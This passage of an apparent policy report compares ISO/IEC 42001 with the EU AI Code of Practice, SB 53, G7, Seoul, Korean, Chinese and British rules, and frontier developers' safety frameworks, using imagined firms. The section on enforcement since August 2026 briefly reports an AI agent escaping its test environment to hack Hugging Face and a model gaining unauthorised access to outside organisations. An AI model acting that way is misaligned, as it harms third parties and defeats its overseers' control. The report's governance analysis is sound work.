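How far a company can rely on a management standard therefore depends on the wording of each measure. Model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation must all be at least state-of-the-art, and management standards provide little help with any of them. For security, monitoring after release and incident reporting, the Code mostly requires "adequate" or "appropriate" measures. The glossary allows an appropriate measure to be a best practice if it is suitable and necessary for the purpose. Under Recital (a), however, appropriate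 measures will "often" have to be at least state-of-the-art, unless the company can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced.

In recital (f), signatories recognise that a company advances the state of the art if it can show equal or superior safety by more efficient means. A company could in principle make this argument for a process from an ISO standard, but it would need results to support it.

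Alder would also need records, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of why they chose a particular best practice or state-of-the-art process and to give the AI Office those reasons on request. Showing that its yearly internal audit under ISO/IEC 42001 had caught two skipped evaluations before a release would be a much better reason than saying that 42001 is an international standard.

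The safety and security framework as a whole must also be state-of-the-art. A company can still use ISO/IEC 42001 for part of it, taking the audit cycle and corrective actions from the standard and the evaluation methods from recent research. Once a model is on the market, the Code requires the company to reassess the framework at least every 12 months, which is much easier with a working management system.

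### Who is responsible for risk

Measure 8.1, on who in the company is responsible for systemic risk, is the part of the Code closest to a management standard. It lists four responsibilities and an arrangement for each. If a company adopts all four arrangements, as appropriate for its risks, the measure "is presumed to be fulfilled". This presumption covers one measure in a voluntary code and does not give the company a presumption of conformity with the Act.

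The table matches the arrangements with the nearest parts of ISO/IEC 42001. "Board" means what the Code calls the management body in its supervisory function.

| Responsibility | Arrangement in Measure 8.1 | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What a certified company may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk | 9.3, management review | Oversight by anyone other than the managers who run the system |
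| Ownership | Executives in charge of research, products or similar work manage the risks and assign lower-level duties to operational managers | 5.3, on roles, and 6.1.3, on approving the treatment of risks | An owner at executive level for each systemic risk |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who is not responsible for research, products or other risky core business supports and monitors the work | 5.3, on reporting to top management, and 9.1, on monitoring | An executive for risk who is independent of research and products |
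| Assurance | A head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the processes are adequate | 9.2, internal audit | A direct line from the auditors to the board |

The gaps come mostly from the standard's loose definition of "top management", which can be the head of a single division. A company can conform even if that one person assigns the roles, reviews the results and receives the audit findings. Measure 8.1 assumes a structure common in banks, in which one group takes risks, a second monitors them, a third audits the first two, and the board oversees all three.

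Suppose that at Alder the head of research approves the plan for treating risks, accepts the remaining risk, and chairs the yearly management review. The internal auditors report to her, though they don't audit their own work. A certification body could accept this arrangement. Under Measure 8.1, she is a suitable owner of the risk because she runs the work that creates it. But she can't also be the executive who monitors it, and her review doesn't count as oversight by the board.

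To qualify for the presumption, Alder would have to appoint a chief risk officer with no responsibility for research or products, make a board committee responsible for oversight, and have the head of internal audit report to that committee. It could keep its role descriptions, audit programme and records. What the audits assess would also have to change somewhat. An internal audit under ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether the management system meets the standard and the company's own requirements, and whether the company has put it into practice effectively. The Code calls for assurance that the processes are adequate for systemic risk.

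The outside auditor who certifies Alder could in principle supply some of that assurance, since Measure 8.1 lists third-party auditors among the possible providers. But an auditor who checks only for conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 would have no reason to judge whether Alder's biological risk tests are good enough.

Alder could also skip the listed arrangements, because the measure only requires clear responsibilities across all levels of the organisation, as suitable for its structure. A company can therefore justify a different design. Small and medium-sized companies have lighter arrangements, and one board member may take on most of the oversight.

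The other two measures under this commitment overlap more loosely with ISO/IEC 42001. Measure 8.2 requires adequate staff, money, information and computing power for those responsible, while clause 7.1 of the standard requires the necessary resources in general. Measure 8.3 is about a healthy risk culture, and its examples include acting on reports from staff and not retaliating against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. Annex A of the standard has a control on reporting concerns, so a certified company already has part of what Measure 8.3 calls for.

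The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from 28 October, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. The report interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, and ends with a detailed checklist for companies. Its summary doesn't mention ISO standards but draws a comparison with best practices in other safety-critical industries, which fits a measure built around boards, risk officers and auditors. A company preparing for questions from the AI Office should therefore start with the checklist and use its ISO/IEC 42001 documents to fill in the answers.

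### Signatories and everyone else

The early signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with some much smaller firms. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the European Commission (2025) noted that it would have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". According to the March 2026 version of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

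A company that hasn't signed the Code has the same legal duties as one that has, but it needs to explain how its own approach meets them. GovAI notes that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of that approach. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code, and warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

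Birch, the imagined developer that follows no management standard, could sign the Code and answer the AI Office measure by measure. If Alder didn't sign, it could base its explanation on ISO/IEC 42001 and wouldn't be bound by the Code's definition of the state of the art. But officials would still compare Alder's explanation with the Code and notice what was missing, such as the independent risk executive or the incident deadlines. Staying outside the Code to rely on ISO standards would probably be more work for Alder than signing, and the result would be less certain.

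### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for models on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Through the AI Office, it can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began.

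The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes a change of tone after a very cooperative first year. The AI Office now expects providers to have prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office has also opened complaint channels for companies that build on a model and for whistleblowers. An Alder employee could use the whistleblower channel to report that the company had skipped an audit it described to the AI Office.

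Two incidents from the summer have become the first real test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent requests to both companies after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

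In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

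A company could answer few of these questions directly with a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify how to keep an agent inside a test environment, whereas the Code's Appendix 4.4 calls for sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems. But to answer the question about changed practices, a company that had properly followed clause 10 of the standard, on corrective action, could send the AI Office its record of what had gone wrong and what it had changed.

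If Cedar, the imagined developer that claimed alignment with a standard it had never put into practice, repeated that claim in reply to a formal request, the Act would allow the Commission to fine it for supplying incorrect or misleading information. The Commission could do so even if Cedar had no duty to follow the standard.

The AI Office still relies heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk also describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others, who point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to verify them. They single out how much computing power a developer has used and whether its evaluation results are correct. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 wouldn't normally verify either, so ISO certification wouldn't normally provide this outside check.

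## International commitments and laws in other countries

Outside the EU and the United States, the texts that refer frontier developers to standards are mostly voluntary. They include the G7 governments' code of conduct and the commitments that sixteen companies made to the British and South Korean governments in Seoul in 2024. South Korea also has a binding act. Nearly all of these texts only encourage the use of standards. China, by contrast, makes some of its standards compulsory, though not the one on AI management.

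### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from late 2023, lists eleven voluntary actions. Action 10 encourages organisations to help develop "international technical standards" and, "where appropriate", to use them. A company that doesn't do so isn't in breach of the code, and "where appropriate" lets it decide when using a standard makes sense.

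The code names no standard. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 at about the same time, so the code could hardly have named it. It is debatable whether a management standard counts as "technical" under Action 10. The action's examples include watermarking and testing methods, which are technical in the ordinary sense, but also cybersecurity policies and public reporting, which concern how a company organises itself. On balance, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 probably both qualify.

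The verb is firmer in Action 4, under which organisations "should" establish or join mechanisms to "develop, advance, and adopt, where appropriate, shared standards". A developer could do this by joining an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum and still be free to reject any standards the body produced.

ISO/IEC 42001 would help most with Action 5, which doesn't mention standards. Action 5 calls for risk management policies that the company updates regularly, staff who know their duties under them, and accountability processes. A company with a working ISO/IEC 42001 system already has most of that. But under Action 5, the company should also disclose its governance policies, while the ISO standard requires it to share its AI policy with outsiders only "as appropriate". Alder, the imagined developer with a certificate, could therefore keep the certificate and still fall short of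 the code.

One document from the G7 process does name ISO/IEC 42001, but it is for small companies that use AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, which came out of Canada's 2025 presidency, recommends the standard as a resource for identifying risks. It also advises small firms that choosing vendors "whose products conform to AI standards" gives them more assurance. That is a little misleading for ISO/IEC 42001, which isn't a product standard. Still, such advice may affect developers through their customers before Action 10 has any effect on them.

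### What the OECD asks developers

The G7 had the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, build a reporting system for the code. The system launched in February 2025. Three of the 39 questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* concern standards. They cover risk assessment, labelling of AI-generated content, and management. The management question asks whether the reporting organisation uses "international technical standards or best practices for AI risk management and governance policies".

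Birch follows no management standard, but it can truthfully answer yes because the question includes the words "or best practices". It could describe how it compares its safety framework each year with those of other developers, without mentioning ISO.

Reporting is voluntary, but for a company that chooses to report, the form works much like California's disclosure duty. The company must answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks only that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. It doesn't assess the substance of the answers. It may remove a company from its public list if it finds that the company gave untrue information or acted inconsistently with its report, though it is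 hard to see how the OECD would discover this without checking.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows that answers need not contain much detail. The company answered the question about management by referring to two sections of its own website and to another site for its "compliance and security certifications". Readers have to consult those sites to find out which standard Anthropic follows and for which part of the company.

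*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined all 24 first-round reports that companies had submitted by late November 2025. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third of them relied heavily on links to other sources. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, one focused on a single model, and ten mixed the two. This flexibility let very different organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare. The problem is especially awkward for standards, because a certificate's value depends on its scope and the form has no question about scope.

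The OECD (2026) launched a second version in May, with separate paths for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy AI. Take-up has grown, and the OECD published 35 reports between the start of October and late November 2026, including new ones from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD expressly says that listing is not certification, and the list also includes a preparatory school in South Korea, so being listed does not show that a company manages frontier risks well.

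The main legal risk in filling in the form comes from other laws. If Cedar answered that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 to manage catastrophic risk, when it has never implemented the standard, SB 53's ban on false statements would apply, and the OECD might eventually delist it.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them. It also lists developers from countries with quite different laws, such as Zhipu.ai in China, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung in South Korea. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

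Signatories to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) "will contribute to and take into account emerging best practice, international standards, and science" on identifying, assessing and mitigating AI risks. This sentence is at the end of paragraph V in the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

The word "will" is stronger than the G7's "encouraged", and the sentence has no "where appropriate" qualifier. If a legislature enacted it, it would create a duty to consider standards, which falls in the middle of the scale. But it is only a promise to two governments, neither of which gave itself any power to enforce it. A signatory that never considered a standard would break its promise without breaking any law. The legal force is therefore about the same as that of the Hiroshima code, although the promise is more definite.

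The commitment is also only to take standards into account, so a company can keep it by reading ISO/IEC 42001 and deciding against it. Birch's statement that it had considered the standard and preferred its own thresholds would be enough, if true. The weakness is that a company can take a standard into account without keeping any record of having done so. Paragraph VII helps somewhat, because it commits signatories to public transparency about how they carry out the other paragraphs, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

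The rest of the text goes beyond what a management standard can supply. Signatories undertake to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, to explain how they chose them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company decides all of this for itself. The closest match to the standard is paragraph VI, on assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, which a certified company should easily meet. Anthropic lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certification among the risk measures that it links to both the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code. This is a fair use of the certificate because both texts invite companies to use standards, but neither gives a certified company any advantage over Birch.

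The commitments may have more force under California's SB 53 than they have on their own. Most of the leading developers have signed them, which makes them a good candidate for one of the law's "industry-consensus best practices", and South Korea's science minister said at the time that he expected them to become a best practice. If a developer promised to follow the commitments in its California framework, they would become enforceable there.

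### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, explains that extra risk duties apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. California uses the same figure, but Korea also considers whether the system uses state-of-the-art technology and how broad its impact is.

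South Korea's AI Framework Act covers standards in Article 14, headed "Standardization of AI technology" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English edition. The article sits between one on supporting AI development and one on training data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes this part of the law as "encouragement of technological standardization to support SMEs and start-ups", and it counts as encouragement on the scale. It is industrial policy, like the act's support for data centres, and is aimed at companies much smaller than a frontier developer.

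Article 32 sets out the safety duties for the largest systems. On the day the act took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT released guidelines on how to meet them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*, they cover how to tell whether the duties apply, who is responsible, how to identify, evaluate and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks over a system's whole life, and how to set up continuous monitoring.

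Much of this resembles clauses 6, 8 and 9 of ISO/IEC 42001. If Alder offered a large enough model in Korea, it could reuse its risk assessments and monitoring records, as long as its certified management system covered that model and the relevant risks. The certificate wouldn't change what Alder has to prove, and the ministry would still judge whether it had met the Korean duty.

Korea's draft decree has a stronger rule for companies that comply with certain other Korean laws. In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) announced that a company that fulfils its duties under those laws would count as having fulfilled the matching duties in the AI act. The rule was meant to avoid duplicating other ministries' rules, such as those for medical products and finance. It works much like California's option for reporting incidents under federal documents. Both provisions give this status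 to texts written by a government, which ISO standards are not.

Companies have faced little pressure so far. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the ministry would wait a year before imposing fines, to give companies time to prepare. If the ministry does, nobody will learn before 2027 how much weight it gives a company's management records when considering a penalty.

### China's mixture of adopted and domestic standards

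China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes as a national standard, GB/T 45081-2024. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so Chinese developers do not have to follow it. Like the European edition, it is an official text with no legal effect of its own.

Chinese standards with the prefix "GB" alone are compulsory. One of them, GB 45438-2025, applies directly to companies that offer generative AI and has specified since September 2025 how they must label AI-generated content. This is the strongest kind of reference on the scale, but it is to a Chinese product standard, not an international management standard.

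A third standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets security requirements for generative AI services, including requirements for training data and for testing a model's answers. It is only recommended, but providers have good reason to follow it because they must file public chatbots with the authorities, who used an earlier version of these requirements to judge the filings.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 2.0 in September 2025, comes closer to the subject of the Western frontier laws because it discusses misuse for weapons and loss of control over AI. It is guidance, and following it has no defined legal effect. Much like the EU, China adopted the international standard on how a company should organise itself and wrote its own rules where the state wanted a particular result.

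### A British code written to become a standard

The governments above refer to standards or adopt them, but for AI security the British government wrote a code first and then took it to a standards body. It published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025 and intended from the start for the code to become a global standard at ETSI, a European standards body alongside CEN and CENELEC. Four in five respondents to a public consultation had supported the plan.

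The code is therefore written like a standard. Its thirteen principles consist of numbered provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A table explains that "shall" indicates "a requirement for the voluntary Code", wording that suits a text headed for a standards committee, although it sounds contradictory. A company that ignores a "shall" provision breaks no British law. Once the provision is in a standard, however, any company that claims to conform must follow it, and outsiders can check.

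ETSI published the requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. By early 2026 it had turned them into a full European standard, EN 304 223, keeping the thirteen principles. EN 18286, by comparison, took more than three years. Having a complete, government-backed draft evidently saves a lot of time, but ETSI also had an easier task because it didn't have to match each clause to a law.

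The Commission didn't request EN 304 223, so the standard gives nobody a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

The British government also promised to update its code to match ETSI's standard, so an ETSI committee can now, in effect, rewrite British guidance. An undated reference in a law transfers influence in the same way, but the transfer matters less here because the guidance is voluntary.

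Much of the British code would be easy for a frontier developer to meet. To prevent the theft of model weights, it requires "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential, while the EU's Code of Practice specifies the strength of encryption and how often to review access. The British code is broader than ISO/IEC 27001 in some ways, since it covers attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. A developer could cite EN 304 223 when it reports on its security under the EU Code.

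The code could also affect developers through their customers. Under provision 2.7, a company that works with an external provider "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment and "should" ensure that the provider adheres to the code. If a British bank adopted the code and wanted to build a service on Birch's model, it would have reason to ask Birch about each of the thirteen principles, and Birch might lose the contract if it refused to answer.

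## What frontier developers publish and certify

OpenAI and xAI name ISO/IEC 42001 in the frameworks they published for SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, while Google names no ISO standard in its own. Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which it announced more than eight months before Newsom signed SB 53. But OpenAI, xAI and Google decide whether to release a model using risk criteria they wrote themselves, not conformity with an ISO standard.

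### The current frameworks

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plans for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI's (2025) first framework for the law is dated 30 December, two days before the law took effect. In the months before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, Meta published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Google DeepMind its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and xAI (2026) a new version of its framework.

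| Document | Date | Standards named | Relation the company claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | None in the announcement | None in the announcement; Anthropic reports its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate separately |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | 8 April 2026 | No ISO or NIST standard in the sections on governance and risk thresholds | Refers to "risk management standards" in general |
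| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | No ISO or NIST standard; uses RAND's security levels | "Generally aligned" with RAND's levels |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | ISO 42001, the NIST framework, and ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 | "Informed by" the first two, "aligned with" the others, certified to ISO 27001 |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | The NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST 800-171 | "References" the first two and bases its security on the third |

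Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document for legal compliance and another for their own policy. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the new document as an explanation of how its practices fit the law.

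This split affects how far California can enforce a promise to follow a standard. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI identifies the new document as that framework. If OpenAI promised to follow a standard only in its Preparedness Framework, California probably couldn't enforce the promise in the same way, although the law's ban on false statements could still apply.

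Google doesn't appear to have a separate compliance document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI researcher, tentatively welcomes this and argues that the other two companies didn't need a separate one either. A single document is easier for readers who want to know what a company has bound itself to.

### What the companies write about standards

OpenAI writes that its approach to frontier safety is "informed by" emerging national and international standards, including ISO 42001 and the NIST framework. This vague wording carries little legal risk under SB 53, since it would be false only if the standards had played no part in OpenAI's approach. The same paragraph mentions industry best practices and the idea of responsible scaling policies, which OpenAI credits to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The paragraph therefore covers all three categories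 in SB 53's disclosure clause.

OpenAI is more definite about security, and describes its information security and privacy programme as aligned with four ISO standards. ISO 27001 covers information security in general, and the other three cover cloud services, personal data in public clouds, and privacy management. OpenAI also lists ISO 27001 certification, which an outsider can at least verify, among the ways it validates its security controls. It lists SOC 2 Type II audits too, in which an accounting firm checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months.

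The framework doesn't give the scope of the ISO 27001 certificate. SB 53 addresses the security of unreleased model weights, which a company may keep on research computers that its customers never use. A certificate for ChatGPT's business services would be little evidence that those computers are secure. OpenAI says its security programme protects model weights, but the certificate may cover only part of that programme.

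In its December 2025 framework, xAI mentioned the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and best practices from the Frontier Model Forum. These are one example of each category in the California clause, in the same order, so the sentence appears to have been written to address the statute. xAI said it evaluates these standards in annual reviews and integrates them into its benchmarks and safeguards.

It is hard to see what integrating ISO/IEC 42001 into a benchmark would involve, because the standard contains no tests of what a model can do. xAI's only example was "aligning WMDP with biosecurity consensus". WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and a consensus among biosecurity experts isn't an ISO or NIST standard. The promise of an annual review is more concrete, because xAI would arguably breach its own framework if nobody there looked at the two standards during a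 yearly review.

The June 2026 version keeps the sentence but drops the example and the mention of the Frontier Model Forum. As a result, the sentence no longer covers industry best practices, which SB 53 also requires a developer to address. For security, xAI adds SOC 2 Type II evaluations and NIST 800-171, a set of requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. xAI does not claim to hold an ISO certificate.

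Other changes were more important. In December, xAI's policy was to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. The June framework drops both criteria, which could have blocked a release, but keeps the reference to ISO/IEC 42001, which has never blocked one.

Google's framework addresses the subject without citing ISO. Google describes it as "informed by the broader conversation" on frontier safety frameworks, and links in a footnote to a British government paper, METR, the Frontier Model Forum, and pages by Anthropic and OpenAI. One link leads to Anthropic's announcement of its SB 53 framework, so Google cites a competitor, which California's wording on best practices seems to allow.

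But the clause also covers national and international standards. If this framework is Google's complete answer to SB 53, Google says little about those two categories. It may well use such standards in practice. In its report for the G7 code, on the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* site, Google wrote that its taxonomy of AI risks builds on guidelines such as the NIST framework. It doesn't mention this in the safety framework.

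Meta's framework refers to "risk management standards across the company" without naming any. It gives the example of a "Lines of Defense" model, which divides responsibility for risk among several teams. Measure 8.1 of the EU Code takes the same approach. Although Meta hadn't signed the Code as of January 2026, its framework is closer to the Code on this point than to ISO/IEC 42001.

### Borrowed sentences

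The companies' wording also suggests that their drafters look to other developers' frameworks for guidance. In June, xAI published two consecutive sentences on residual risk that match, word for word, two that OpenAI had published in May. In the second, the company commits to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". xAI's framework defines no risk tiers, while OpenAI's defines three each for cyberattacks, for biological and other weapons, and for loss of control. Another passage in xAI's framework, on how its approach may change as it learns more about future models, closely follows one in Google's.

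A shared source, such as the same law firm, could explain some of the shared wording. Still, the companies evidently consult each other's frameworks when writing their own and borrow sentences from them, while they at most mention ISO/IEC 42001. This borrowing is a weakness if nobody checks whether the sentences fit the company that borrowed them.

### What decides a release

All the companies that describe their release decisions in detail start from what a model can do or how much it could contribute to a disaster. OpenAI compares a model with its risk tiers, considers the safeguards, and deploys it only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Its legal team may consider "new industry best practices and standards" at a yearly assessment of the framework. A new edition of ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore lead OpenAI to revise the framework, but it wouldn't by itself stop a model's release.

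Meta sorts models into three risk levels, according to whether they could substantially contribute to scenarios such as a large cyberattack. To illustrate its criteria for biological weapons, it says a model has to refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under a range of adversarial attacks. Meta has at least published a figure that a model can fail to reach, though it is debatable whether 40% is enough.

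Google comes closest to tying an outside yardstick to a model. It uses the security levels from RAND's report on protecting model weights and recommends one for each dangerous capability:

- For models that help people carry out weapons attacks or cyberattacks, or that manipulate people on a large scale, Google recommends level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups.
- For models that have substantially accelerated AI development, it recommends level 3.
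- For models that can fully automate the work of any of Google's teams improving AI, it recommends level 4, and wants the whole industry to do the same.

The first list of measures includes background checks and round-the-clock incident response. A model can pass the security part of the release decision by reaching the recommended RAND level. Google may also proceed without reaching that level if it "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for example because the security matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its specific measures, and quotes RAND's warning that those measures aren't a complete standard.

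ISO/IEC 42001 could have a similar role. The standard requires a company to set risk criteria, and a developer could use its capability thresholds as those criteria. A certification auditor could then ask for the record of a particular release and check whether the company had applied the thresholds, but wouldn't judge whether they were adequate. OpenAI, xAI and Google do not describe a link between their thresholds and the standard in their frameworks.

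### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier labs to have one. Schellman Compliance, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, issued the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* also cites the standard. Anthropic has been in that registry since 21 October 2025, at the level that requires a third-party audit.

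The registry exists to let customers of cloud services compare their suppliers' security, so an entry there is a fairly good sign that a company wants to reassure those customers. Anthropic also hopes that the certificate will reassure "our partners and the public". Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists the certificate under external certifications, as independent validation of the company's risk frameworks.

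How much Anthropic's certificate validates depends on its scope. Anthropic describes it as covering "our AI management system", which could mean everything from a model's first training run to its retirement, or only the part of the company that runs Claude for customers. The announcement refers to testing, transparency and assigned responsibilities, which would fit either reading. From these descriptions, an outsider can't tell whether the certificate covers decisions to train or release a frontier model.

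The frameworks don't reliably show which other developers are certified. Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework doesn't mention its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so OpenAI and xAI could also hold certificates that their frameworks don't mention. Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to large companies that often ask for ISO certificates. Any certificates they hold may well cover those services but not the training of new models, which could only be confirmed from the wording of each certificate.

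### How scope is set and what ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The certification body audits only within the scope that the company has chosen. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets out the procedure:

1. The company applies and describes the scope it wants.
2. The certification body checks that it has competent auditors for that scope and works out how long the audit should take.
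3. The auditors first review the company's documents and readiness, and then examine whether the system works in practice.
4. Someone who didn't take part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
5. The auditors return at least once a year, and the company needs recertification after three years.

The certificate has to state the activities, products and services it covers, without being misleading or ambiguous. That rule helps, but an accurate scope can still leave an outsider unsure what it includes. If the certificate of Alder, the imagined developer, covered "the development and operation of Alder Chat", development might include training the model behind the chat service, or only building the app around a model that another team had trained. A reader interested in catastrophic risk should look for words such as "training" or "release of foundation models" and, if they are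 missing, ask Alder whether the certificate covers those activities.

A certificate issued to one of a company's legal entities might not cover another. At OpenAI, one entity is responsible for complying with SB 53, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the company's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code there. Outsiders would also want to see the statement of applicability, which shows the controls that the company left out, but companies don't have to publish it.

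The *AI Governance Handbook* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the ISO additions of 2025 and describes it as requirements for audit and certification bodies. It supplements the general requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ones specific to AI, notably on what auditors need to know about the technology. This knowledge matters because an auditor with a background only in information security could check that a company had assessed a model's risks without being able to tell whether the assessment made sense.

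The new standard, ISO/IEC 42006, still lets the company choose the scope, and auditors still assess management rather than test a model. Anthropic announced its certificate before the standard came out, so Schellman's first audit can't have followed the published text. On the usual three-year cycle, Anthropic would need recertification around the beginning of 2028.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs Appia, an initiative to translate international standards into practical assessment criteria. It describes third-party checks of conformity with standards as "a critical missing trust layer". That description is reasonable at present, since OpenAI's own reference to ISO 42001 contains nothing a third party could check.

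### Studies that compare the frameworks

Several groups have compared company frameworks, though nobody seems to have scored how companies answer SB 53's item on standards. The most detailed scoring is in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance, and they adapt principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

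The first three headings use the vocabulary of ISO 31000, so a company could score well in this study by managing risk as ISO recommends without mentioning ISO. Writing "we reference ISO/IEC 42001" wouldn't by itself raise a company's score, because it wouldn't add a risk threshold or an independent reviewer. Scoring practices rather than citations is the better way to judge safety, but the scores can't show whether the legal references to standards had any effect.

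The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. It chose these five as the most established examples, not the best. Microsoft's 2025 framework belongs to the generation written before SB 53 took effect.

Two other comparisons start from the EU Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches existing practices with the Code's safety and security measures. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares measures such as 8.1, on responsibility for risk, with the companies' own texts. Most of the frameworks in these 2025 studies have since been replaced or supplemented, so the studies are mainly useful as a record of what companies did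 before the laws applied.

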